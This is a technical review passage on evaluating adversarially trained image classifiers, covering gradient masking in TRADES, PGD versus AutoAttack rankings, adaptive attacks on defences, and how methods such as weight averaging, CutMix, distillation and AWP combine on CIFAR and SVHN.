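Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients no longer lead attacks to harmful perturbations that still exist. Accuracy under PGD then overstates the network's robustness. A typical sign is that a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a gradient-based one, even though it has less information.

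The k-Winners-Take-All defence deliberately masks gradients with an activation function whose output jumps when the input changes slightly. The CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested had 79.28% clean accuracy, and FAB did not fool it on any image. APGD on cross-entropy left 39.99% robust accuracy, but Square Attack left only 20.44%.

Masking can also appear by accident. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 several times, changing only the random seed. The table compares a normal run with a masked one.

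| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Anyone choosing between these networks by clean accuracy and PGD-10 would pick the masked one, which is about half as robust. All ten runs with a penalty weight β of 1 were masked, as were seven of ten with β = 3 and none with β = 6. These runs kept the learning rate constant. When Li and colleagues lowered it at epochs 100 and 150, all three runs with β = 1 were still masked, but none with β = 3 or 6 were.

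They suggest that the TRADES penalty encourages masking, because the network can reduce the penalty either by becoming robust or by making the training attack fail. In some epochs with masking, accuracy was higher on perturbed training images than on clean ones.

A measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, can detect this during training. If PGD has moved an image from $x^0$ to $x^k$ and the loss gradient there is $g$, then

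$$\mathrm{FOSC}=\epsilon\,\|g\|_1-\langle x^k-x^0,\;g\rangle.$$

FOSC is a linear estimate of how much further the loss could rise within the permitted region. A value near zero means that the attack has converged, while a sudden jump suggests masking. Li and colleagues responded to each jump by adding noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch, and they excluded checkpoints with a high FOSC from selection. These steps brought AutoAttack accuracy back to 19.99%, from an average of 12.92% in the masked runs. AWP did not solve the problem, so including weight perturbation in a combined recipe does not protect against masking.

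### How the ranking changes

The table shows Hameed and Buesser's CIFAR-10 results at the best checkpoint, including the two arms with boundary examples.

| Training method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.64% | 48.04% | 4.60 |
| Temporal ensembling | 55.69% | 49.99% | 5.70 |
| Temporal ensembling, boundary examples | 55.26% | 50.17% | 5.09 |
| MLCAT-WP | 58.16% | 50.43% | 7.73 |
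| MLCAT-WP, temporal ensembling | 58.48% | 50.67% | 7.81 |
| MLCAT-WP, temporal ensembling, boundary examples | 59.20% | 50.38% | 8.82 |

The arm with all three methods ranks first under PGD-20 but third under AutoAttack. Adding boundary examples to the combination raises robust accuracy by 0.72 points under PGD-20 but lowers it by 0.29 under AutoAttack, and both differences are several times the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-100, adding temporal ensembling to MLCAT-WP raises robust accuracy by 0.29 points under PGD-20 but lowers it by 0.06 under AutoAttack.

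On CIFAR-10, the gains from temporal ensembling and weight perturbation overlap by nearly the same amount under PGD-20 and AutoAttack. When the two methods are combined, about 90% of the smaller gain disappears under PGD-20 and 88% under AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy drops by about 8 points between the two attacks in all three arms with weight perturbation, compared with 4.6 for plain training. Low confidence could explain the larger drop without any gradient masking. Late in training, the average probability of the true class on training images was about 0.4 with MLCAT-WP and above 0.5 with plain training. When a network's confidence is low, the cross-entropy gradient points towards many wrong classes at once, so following it can raise the loss without changing the prediction.

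Suppose an image has four possible classes and the right one has a logit of 2.0. The table compares two perturbations.

| Logits after the attack | Cross-entropy loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 | 1.31 | Right |
| 2.0, 2.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.87 | Wrong |

PGD on cross-entropy can favor a perturbation that leaves the prediction correct over one that fools the network. AutoAttack's targeted attacks search for the kind that fools it. This difference would also explain why Robust Weight Perturbation's lead over AWP shrank under an attack with a different loss.

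Separate results for AutoAttack's four parts would test whether the choice of loss or gradient masking explains the drop in robust accuracy from PGD-20 to AutoAttack. If APGD on cross-entropy gives accuracy close to PGD-20's and targeted DLR accounts for the drop, the choice of loss explains it. If Square Attack lowers accuracy more than PGD-20 does, masking is more likely. Hameed and Buesser report only the combined score.

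Papers from 2026 show similar reversals. Gonçalves and colleagues compared eight add-on defences for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their own module, A3, gained 9.54 points over plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but only 3.00 under AutoAttack. CAS gained 0.90 under PGD-20 but lost 0.88 under AutoAttack. FPCM ranked last of the eight under PGD-20 but third under AutoAttack.

### TRADES and temporal ensembling on SVHN

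The largest change comes from Dong and colleagues' best checkpoints on SVHN. C&W-1000 is a 1,000-step attack on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest logit among the wrong classes.

| Training method | PGD-10 | PGD-1000 | C&W-1000 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 54.51% | 52.22% | 48.66% | 46.61% |
| Temporal ensembling | 59.74% | 57.71% | 54.55% | 51.44% |
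| TRADES | 59.50% | 52.78% | 52.76% | 40.36% |
| TRADES with temporal ensembling | 59.81% | 58.24% | 54.00% | 51.45% |

Temporal ensembling adds 0.31 points to TRADES under PGD-10 and 11.09 under AutoAttack. The interaction between the two methods also changes sign, from −4.92 points under PGD-10, which would suggest that they overlap, to the +6.26 calculated earlier under AutoAttack.

Nearly all of this comes from the score for TRADES alone, which PGD-10 seems to overstate badly. Part of the reason is that ten steps are too few. Going from 10 to 1,000 steps lowers the TRADES score by 6.7 points, but lowers the other three arms' scores by only 1.6 to 2.3. The TRADES score is a further 12 points lower under AutoAttack than under the two 1,000-step attacks. Some of that gap may come from the per-image rule, because PGD and C&W can fool different images.

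Masking is another possible cause, but the evidence is mixed. The slow convergence of PGD fits masking. However, Li and colleagues found no masking in ten CIFAR-100 runs with a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 128 images and a β of 6, though they did not test SVHN. Dong and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size on SVHN, and they give the same β for TRADES on CIFAR-10. Running Square Attack alone on the TRADES checkpoint would be a quick way to check for masking.

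### Attacking the system as deployed

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after learning exactly how the defence works. It has to target the whole prediction system, including any step before or after the network.

A combined model is simple to attack when its methods act only during training. The running averages of temporal ensembling and the shifts of weight perturbation are not part of the final model, and early stopping only decides which weights to keep. The result is one ordinary network, which AutoAttack can attack directly. Weight averaging also produces a single network. The tester should attack each arm's own network, because perturbations made for one arm are usually weaker against another.

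An attack on an ensemble of separately trained networks has to follow the gradient of the averaged prediction. Suppose an attack on only the first of two networks lowers its probability for "cat" to 0.45, while the second network still gives 0.90. The average is 0.675, so the ensemble still predicts "cat" and looks robust. An attack on the average might instead find a perturbation that lowers the two probabilities to 0.48 and 0.49, which would fool the ensemble if the remaining probability went to "dog". AutoAttack takes logits as input, so an ensemble that averages probabilities should pass it the logarithms of the averaged probabilities.

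Processing an image before classification can prevent an attacker from getting a useful gradient. If a processing step has no useful gradient, the attacker can run it normally but use a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients. If the step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. For random defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per attack iteration and left out the FAB attack, because its perturbations end so close to the class boundary that a small random change can undo them.

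Earlier combinations of defences often seemed stronger than they were because they had not been tested against attackers who knew about them. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied a detector that compares a network's predictions for an image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. Its inventors had tested it against attackers who did not know about it. When attackers knew about the detector, combining colour reduction with smoothing was not much stronger than colour reduction alone. Three unrelated detectors together were also barely harder to fool than the strongest of them.

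In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although nearly all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. Many of these papers claimed that their defence worked better when combined with adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak. Evaluations of a combined model should therefore compare it with plain adversarial training under an attack that works on both.

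The same mistakes recur in evaluations of newer defences. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews work on diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. The method's apparent robustness fell sharply once researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough random draws. The review also describes an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, so even an AutoAttack score is an upper bound on robust accuracy.

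Talluri also reports a screening measure that is about 30 times faster than attacking the model. Its rankings agree with AutoAttack's at a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, which means the two put about 90% of pairs of models in the same order. The measure is useful for discarding weak models, but the pairs it gets wrong are likely to be the close ones, and the arms of a combination experiment often differ by less than a point.

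### What a RobustBench score can settle

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack under fixed perturbation limits, which makes robust accuracies from different papers comparable. However, the models use different networks, and some are trained on extra data. The most robust of its 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 scores 75.28% with a very large Wide ResNet, while the best arm in Hameed and Buesser's experiment scores 50.67% with a ResNet-18. The gap between those scores provides almost no evidence about temporal ensembling or weight perturbation. A combination experiment can still use RobustBench's attack and limits.

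### Clean accuracy as a second score

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-100 images. For exact design matches alone, the gaps were 7.9 and 14.0 points.

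The table applies the same idea to Hameed and Buesser's best checkpoints on CIFAR-10, using Bunzel's figure of 93.02% for an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Training method | Clean | Below an ordinary ResNet-18 (points) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.03% | 10.99 | 48.04% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.11% | 10.91 | 49.99% |
| MLCAT-WP | 82.05% | 10.97 | 50.43% |
| Both | 81.06% | 11.96 | 50.67% |
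| Temporal ensembling, boundary examples | 83.99% | 9.03 | 50.17% |
| Both, boundary examples | 83.71% | 9.31 | 50.38% |

Neither temporal ensembling nor MLCAT-WP lowers clean accuracy at the best checkpoint when used alone, but together they lower it by about a point. At the end of training, temporal ensembling lowers clean accuracy by 1.6 points, MLCAT-WP by 2.6 and the combination by 3.6. Boundary examples raise the combination's clean accuracy by 2.65 points. On CIFAR-100, they raise it by 5.9 points but lower accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5.

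If one arm is better on both scores, the choice is easy. Temporal ensembling with boundary examples beats both plain training and temporal ensembling alone in this way. When one arm is more robust and another more accurate on clean images, the choice depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of images comes from attackers, overall accuracy is

$$(1-q)\times\text{clean accuracy}+q\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

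The more robust arm wins when $q$ exceeds

$$q^*=\frac{\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}+\Delta_{\text{robust}}},$$

where the two differences are what it loses on clean images and what it gains under attack. Adding temporal ensembling to MLCAT-WP costs 0.99 points and gains 0.24, so it pays off only if more than 80% of images are attacks. Leaving boundary examples out of the combination costs 2.65 points and gains 0.29, so the threshold is 90%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, that second threshold falls to about 48%.

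When methods have an adjustable strength, the researcher can compare them more carefully by training each arm at several strengths, plotting clean against robust accuracy, and comparing the arms where their clean accuracy is equal. Robust accuracy has to be measured with a strong attack, as Li and colleagues' TRADES runs on CIFAR-100 with a falling learning rate show.

| β | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
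|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

Lowering β from 6 to 1 raises clean accuracy by 7 points. Robust accuracy hardly changes when measured with PGD-10, but it falls by four fifths when measured with AutoAttack.

### Perturbations outside the threat model

Robust accuracy at 8/255 covers only attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. RobustBench also has a CIFAR-10 track with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single pixel value by up to 0.5, about sixteen times as much. An arm that wins under one limit may lose under the other. Talluri tested leading models against several kinds of perturbation and found a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness.

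Random changes, such as sensor noise, are a milder test than a deliberate attack. For *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets and measured how often predictions stayed correct under random perturbations. Adversarial training usually improved both this and resistance to attacks, but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Methods designed for random perturbations kept higher clean accuracy but resisted attacks less well. If noise is the main concern, adding more remedies for robust overfitting may therefore be the wrong approach.

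Hameed and Buesser report no tests under other limits or random noise, so their arms might rank differently under those conditions. Running AutoAttack at the ℓ2 limit and adding random noise to the test images would need no new training.

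## Other combinations: augmentation, extra data, distillation and new losses

Temporal ensembling and weight perturbation recover mostly the same robustness, but some other pairs of methods combine much better. The clearest case is weight averaging with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes part of one training image into another. On CIFAR-10, CutMix alone seems to lower robust accuracy by about a point and weight averaging alone raises it by less than a point, but together they raise it by almost four points.

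Many reports of successful stacking do not evaluate against a strong attack, do not use early stopping in every arm, or omit one of the four arms, most often the one with the second method alone.

### Weight averaging and augmentation

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with the TRADES loss. They chose checkpoints using 1,024 held-out images and tested these checkpoints with their combined attack, which gives nearly the same scores as AutoAttack. The standard augmentation, pad-and-crop, shifts each image by up to four pixels.

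| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| Pad-and-crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5.0 |

The first two rows cover all four arms (neither method, each alone, and both), and the gains overlap heavily. Pad-and-crop alone gains 11.39 points and averaging alone gains 7.47, but their interaction is −6.69 points, so averaging loses 90% of its gain when combined with pad-and-crop. Almost nobody trains without pad-and-crop, so most baselines already include this overlap.

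Replacing pad-and-crop with CutMix has the opposite effect, with an interaction of about +4.2 points. CutMix with weight averaging also beats pad-and-crop with weight averaging by 3.06 points, so the positive interaction is useful in practice.

The CutMix score without weight averaging is inferred from an ensemble result. Rebuffi and colleagues averaged the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks and reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than one network, which implies 52.53% for a single network. The group's earlier preprint, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), reports a smaller gain from weight averaging, 3.14 points for CutMix with patches of a fixed size, which would make the interaction about +2.4 points. The interaction is positive with either figure, but its size is uncertain.

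Part of the combination's lead may also come from tuning. All these averages used a decay rate of τ = 0.999, which was the best value for CutMix but too high for pad-and-crop. A better-tuned average would raise the pad-and-crop score and reduce that lead.

### Why an averaged model benefits more

Rice and colleagues found that cutout and mixup added little or nothing to early stopping. Rebuffi and colleagues agree that these augmentations do not improve the best single checkpoint. But with CutMix or mixup, robust accuracy stays roughly level after the learning rate drops, so training produces a long series of checkpoints that are about equally good. Weight averaging can combine many of these checkpoints, whereas early stopping uses only one.

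Averaging also requires checkpoints that make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three checkpoints from one CutMix run that had nearly the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly under attack. If averaging corrected all of those errors and introduced no new ones, robust accuracy would rise by 8.9 points. The actual gain is only 3 to 5 points, partly because the attacker can look for new perturbations that fool the averaged network.

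The preprint's other results mostly fit this account. Averaging added 2.05 points to cutout, which still overfits, and up to 5.79 points to mixup, which does not. But mixup started lower, and with averaging it finished only 0.91 points above pad-and-crop, compared with 3.06 for CutMix. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending two images destroys fine detail that a robust network needs, while pasting a patch preserves it.

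When both are used with averaging, CutMix's benefit over pad-and-crop depends on the network and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 gained 1.76 points but lost 2.55 points of clean accuracy. The largest Wide ResNet gained 2.90 points, and its clean accuracy rose by 1.23 points. On SVHN the gain was only 0.49 points. Many SVHN photographs contain several digits, so pasting in part of another picture can easily add a misleading one.

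The gains from two augmentations can also overlap. RandAugment applies random operations such as rotation or a change of contrast. After Rebuffi and colleagues removed the operations that hurt robustness, it gained 2.07 points over pad-and-crop. CutMix gained 3.06 points and the two together gained 3.65, so about 70% of RandAugment's gain disappeared. Rebuffi and colleagues searched twelve settings for the combination, which may account for some of its 0.59-point lead over CutMix alone.

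### Generated images and CutMix

The preprint also tested CutMix with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. The group generated five million images, labelled them with an ordinary classifier, and kept the 100,000 in each class that the classifier scored highest. These images made up 70% of each training batch.

The paper reports results for all four arms in seven settings, all using weight averaging and early stopping. The smaller Wide ResNet has 36 million weights and the larger one has 267 million. Gains are in points over training with neither method.

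| Setting | CutMix alone | Generated images alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, smaller network | 3.06 | 6.29 | 6.29 | −3.06 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 2.93 | 6.44 | 7.06 | −2.31 |
| CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 limit, smaller network | 3.56 | 4.81 | 6.13 | −2.24 |
| CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 limit, larger network | 2.16 | 3.81 | 5.88 | −0.09 |
| CIFAR-100, smaller network | 1.75 | 2.48 | 4.10 | −0.13 |
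| CIFAR-100, larger network | 2.62 | 3.31 | 4.66 | −1.27 |
| SVHN, smaller network | 0.49 | 4.07 | 4.26 | −0.30 |

The gains from the same two methods overlap completely in the first row and add up almost fully in the fourth and fifth. Over ten runs, the group found a spread of 0.39 points for pad-and-crop and 0.24 for CutMix. If those are standard deviations, an interaction calculated from four single scores has a standard error of about 0.65 points. By that estimate, the first three interactions are clearly negative, and the three closest to zero are consistent with gains that add up.

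The preprint concludes that combining the two methods works best with a larger network. Both pairs of CIFAR-10 results support this conclusion, as do the runs with 500,000 extra real images, where CutMix lowered the smaller network's accuracy by 1.0 points and raised the larger network's by 0.7. The CIFAR-100 results do not fit this conclusion, because the gains overlap more in the larger network.

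The training schedule is a confounder. The arms with generated images trained for twice as many epochs, with larger batches, a cosine learning rate and a shorter weight average, so the gain credited to generated images includes the effect of these changes. The effect of CutMix can be measured fairly within each schedule, but the interaction between CutMix and generated images is confounded because it compares CutMix's gains across the two schedules.

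### What a record recipe can show

The larger network with both methods set a CIFAR-10 record of 64.20% for training without external data. The recipe included the TRADES loss, weight averaging, CutMix, generated images and a very large network.

The ablation measures the separate effects of CutMix, generated images and network size. CutMix added 2.93 points on its own and 0.62 after the generated images. The generated images added 6.44 points on their own and 4.13 after CutMix. Moving from the smaller network to the larger one added 2.70 points without the two methods and 3.47 with them. The results do not show what TRADES or weight averaging contributed to the full recipe, because every arm used both.

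The model that now leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking scores 11 points above that record, but its score reflects several methods combined. Anyone who wants to copy just one of them needs a run with only that method removed to see how much it contributes.

### Distillation and weight averaging

In distillation, a trained network called the teacher supplies soft labels for the network being trained. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with weight averaging. Their code uses two teachers, one trained on ordinary images and one trained adversarially. They describe distillation as smoothing the network's outputs and averaging as smoothing its weights.

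Across five datasets and several training methods and attack types, Chen and colleagues report that the combination raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by only 0.22 to 2.03. Those ranges are for the two methods together, so they don't show whether both are needed.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested distillation without averaging. It uses an adversarially trained copy of the same network as the teacher and mixes the teacher's prediction with the one-hot label:

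$$\text{target}=\lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

Here $z$ is the teacher's logits for the perturbed image and $y$ is the one-hot label. A temperature T above 1 makes the teacher's prediction less confident. If the softened prediction is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) for cat, dog and frog and λ is 0.8, the target for an image of a cat is (0.68, 0.24, 0.08).

The paper compared Chen and colleagues' suggested settings with values tuned on perturbed validation images. The results are for a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

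| Training | Best | Last | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| Distillation, T = 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| Distillation, T = 1.47, λ = 0.8 | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |

The gains from tuned distillation and early stopping overlap almost completely. Distillation alone gains 7.38 points over the last plain checkpoint and early stopping alone gains 5.93, but together they gain only 7.63.

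Tuning matters even more when a third method is added. With the suggested settings, distillation leaves a late fall of 2.43 points, some of which weight averaging could prevent, but tuning the settings removes almost all of that fall. An experiment that used the suggested settings could therefore make averaging and distillation look more complementary than they are. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* describes the two as orthogonal and recommends combining them. Averaging could still help by raising the peak, but measuring that gain would require a four-arm test with tuned distillation.

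### Self-distillation, averaging and AWP

Wu and colleagues avoid the separate teacher by mixing the true labels with softened predictions from an averaged copy of the network. On CIFAR-10, the weight on the copy's predictions rises from 0.7 to 0.95 because they become more reliable. The method reduces this weight for any image the copy gets wrong.

The averaged copy also serves as the weight-averaged model, so one run gives scores with and without averaging. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for checkpoints chosen on validation images.

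| Dataset and network | Plain | Averaging | Soft labels | Both | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 48.81% | 49.93% | 50.38% | 50.85% | −0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 52.12% | 53.97% | 53.25% | 54.10% | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 24.95% | 26.27% | 26.87% | 27.51% | −0.68 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 28.45% | 30.22% | 29.35% | 30.46% | −0.66 |
| TinyImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 18.06% | 19.30% | 19.46% | 20.23% | −0.47 |
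| TinyImageNet-200, Wide ResNet | 20.76% | 22.77% | 21.85% | 23.01% | −0.85 |

This experiment has all four arms, a strong attack and early stopping. The combination beats the better single method in every row, by 0.5 to 0.8 points for the ResNet-18 and 0.1 to 0.2 for the Wide ResNet. The interaction is negative in all six rows. Each row seems to come from single runs, so the individual interactions are not very reliable, but if the gains added up, all six would be negative by chance only once in 64 times.

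Some overlap is unsurprising because the soft labels come from the averaged copy of the network, so training on them already gives part of the benefit of averaging.

Wu and colleagues also added AWP, but they do not report AWP alone, so its full interaction with the other two methods is unknown. If weight averaging is treated as part of the baseline, their results include another complete set of arms, for AWP and soft labels. The interactions range from −0.46 to +0.63 points and average about −0.06, so the gains from AWP and soft labels roughly add up once weight averaging is in place, although both are small. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, AWP adds 1.09 points to weight averaging, soft labels add 1.24, and the two together add 2.23.

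The CIFAR-10 result is different when TRADES is the baseline. Weight averaging raised robust accuracy from 50.10% to 51.10%, and adding soft labels raised it to 51.28%. Adding AWP as well lowered it to 50.59%, below TRADES with averaging alone. Clean accuracy also fell to 80.84%, the lowest of the six CIFAR-10 arms. Wu and colleagues suggest that soft labels help less here because TRADES already trains the network towards a soft target. On CIFAR-100, using all three methods still gave TRADES its highest robust accuracy, 27.63%.

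Soft labels with averaging gain more for the training time they add than the same combination with AWP. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, an epoch took 81 seconds with plain training, 83 with soft labels, and 93 with soft labels and AWP. Soft labels with averaging therefore gain 2.04 points for about 2% more time. Adding AWP gains another 0.33 points but raises the extra time to 15%.

The gains from generated images also overlap with those from this stack. On CIFAR-100, averaging, AWP and soft labels raised a ResNet-18 from 24.95% to 28.50%. Wu and colleagues list an earlier model, which used generated images and a similar network, at the same 28.50%. Their own model with generated images and soft labels scored 29.59%, about 2.5 points below the 32.05% expected if the two gains added up. The comparison is rough because the networks and schedules differ, and because the earlier model already used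 weight averaging. The gain from averaging is therefore counted in both single arms, which guarantees some overlap.

### New losses and weight averaging

Some methods change the training loss, as TRADES does. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) proposes a loss called ARoW, which penalises the network more on images where it is less robust. The paper compares ARoW with plain training and three other losses, each with and without weight averaging. The scores are means of three runs for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The last column treats plain training with averaging as one of the single methods.

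| Loss | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging (points) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51.35% | 53.98% | 2.63 | – |
| TRADES | 53.16% | 54.31% | 1.15 | −1.48 |
| HAT | 53.38% | 54.63% | 1.25 | −1.38 |
| ARoW | 52.95% | 55.21% | 2.26 | −0.37 |
| MART | 50.95% | 48.94% | −2.01 | −4.64 |

TRADES beats plain training by 1.81 points without averaging but by only 0.33 with it. The interaction, which is the 1.48-point difference between these gains, is more than five times its standard error of 0.27. ARoW's interaction is about one and a half times its standard error, so ARoW's gain may add fully to the gain from averaging.

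The best loss also depends on whether the recipe includes averaging. HAT leads ARoW by 0.43 points without averaging but trails by 0.58 points with averaging. A researcher who picked the best loss first and then added averaging would choose HAT and miss the better combination, ARoW with averaging.

Averaging made MART less robust, which testing with PGD-20 alone would have missed. It lowered MART's accuracy under AutoAttack by 2 points but raised its accuracy under PGD-20 from 55.67% to 56.04%. Clean accuracy fell by more than 6 points. With the other loss functions, averaging improved accuracy under both attacks.

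### AWP added to published models

Wu, Xia and Wang also present AWP as an addition to stronger training methods. They report these AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10:

| Starting method | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 | 6.6% |
| Pre-training | 54.92% | 57.39% | 2.47 | 5.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 60.05% | 0.52 | 1.3% |

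The gain in the last row is small, probably because AWP works largely by suppressing robust overfitting, and extra images already remove most of that. The higher starting accuracy does not explain the small gain, since AWP also removes a much smaller share of the remaining errors.

But the scores without AWP come from the public leaderboard, where each model was trained with its own recipe, so the gain in each row includes the effect of every difference between the published training run and the new one. A difference in weight decay alone could matter, as Pang and colleagues' TRADES results showed. If the published TRADES model had a less favourable recipe, AWP's true gain there could be closer to the 1.4 points it added to plain training, and the contrast with the last row would be much weaker.

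The 0.52-point gain is also subject to sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.32 points under the 10% disagreement assumed earlier. The results are consistent with AWP adding little to extra data, but confirming this would require a model trained on the extra images with the same code and no AWP.

### Does adding information make methods combine better?

Methods that add information, through new images, augmentation or a teacher model, may generally combine better with other methods than those that only limit overfitting. Limiting overfitting can at most prevent the drop in robust accuracy after its peak, whereas new information could also raise the peak.

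CutMix with weight averaging is good evidence for this rule, as is the semi-supervised training of Rice and colleagues, which lowered robust error to 6.5 points below the early-stopping result. In experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, weight averaging still helped when extra images had removed robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, the gains from CutMix and generated images almost added up in the smaller network.

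Other results go against it. Pad-and-crop is an augmentation, yet 90% of the gain from averaging disappeared when it was used. The gains from CutMix and generated images overlapped completely in the smaller network on CIFAR-10. AWP and soft labels both mainly restrain fitting, but their gains roughly added up once the recipe included weight averaging.

It is difficult to tell whether distillation adds information or only restrains fitting. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* treats the original labels of perturbed images as partly wrong, as Dong and colleagues do. In one of its experiments, ordinary training on a fixed set of adversarially perturbed images overfitted, while training on images with even very strong random noise did not. On this account, the teacher's soft labels correct errors and so add information about the right label. But the benefit of distillation overlapped almost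 entirely with that of early stopping, as one would expect if distillation only restrained fitting.

The teacher used in distillation can itself cause robust overfitting. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) links the overfitting to teachers with overconfident soft labels. Giving more weight to training images whose adversarial examples transfer between teacher and student greatly reduced it. Soft labels therefore don't always help, and the choice of teacher can decide whether distillation improves a combination.

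"Information" also has a looser meaning than usual here. The diffusion model in the preprint learned only from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, as did the classifier that labelled its output. The generated images therefore contained no new observations, yet they raised robust accuracy by more than 6 points. Their advantage seems to be variety. For each new image, the preprint reports whether the closest match was a training image, a test image or another image from the same method. The closest match was a training image for 84% of CutMix images but only 22% of the diffusion model's images. Even crude images from a simple Gaussian model of each class raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points.

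For any pair, it is more useful to ask whether one method supplies something the other can use. Weight averaging needs checkpoints that are equally robust but make different mistakes, and CutMix produces them. AWP and temporal ensembling also keep later checkpoints robust, but they may make those checkpoints more alike, so averaging them would help less. Researchers could test this by repeating Rebuffi and colleagues' comparison of three checkpoints on runs with AWP or temporal ensembling. If each checkpoint had far fewer than 888 unique errors, averaging should help less than it does with CutMix.
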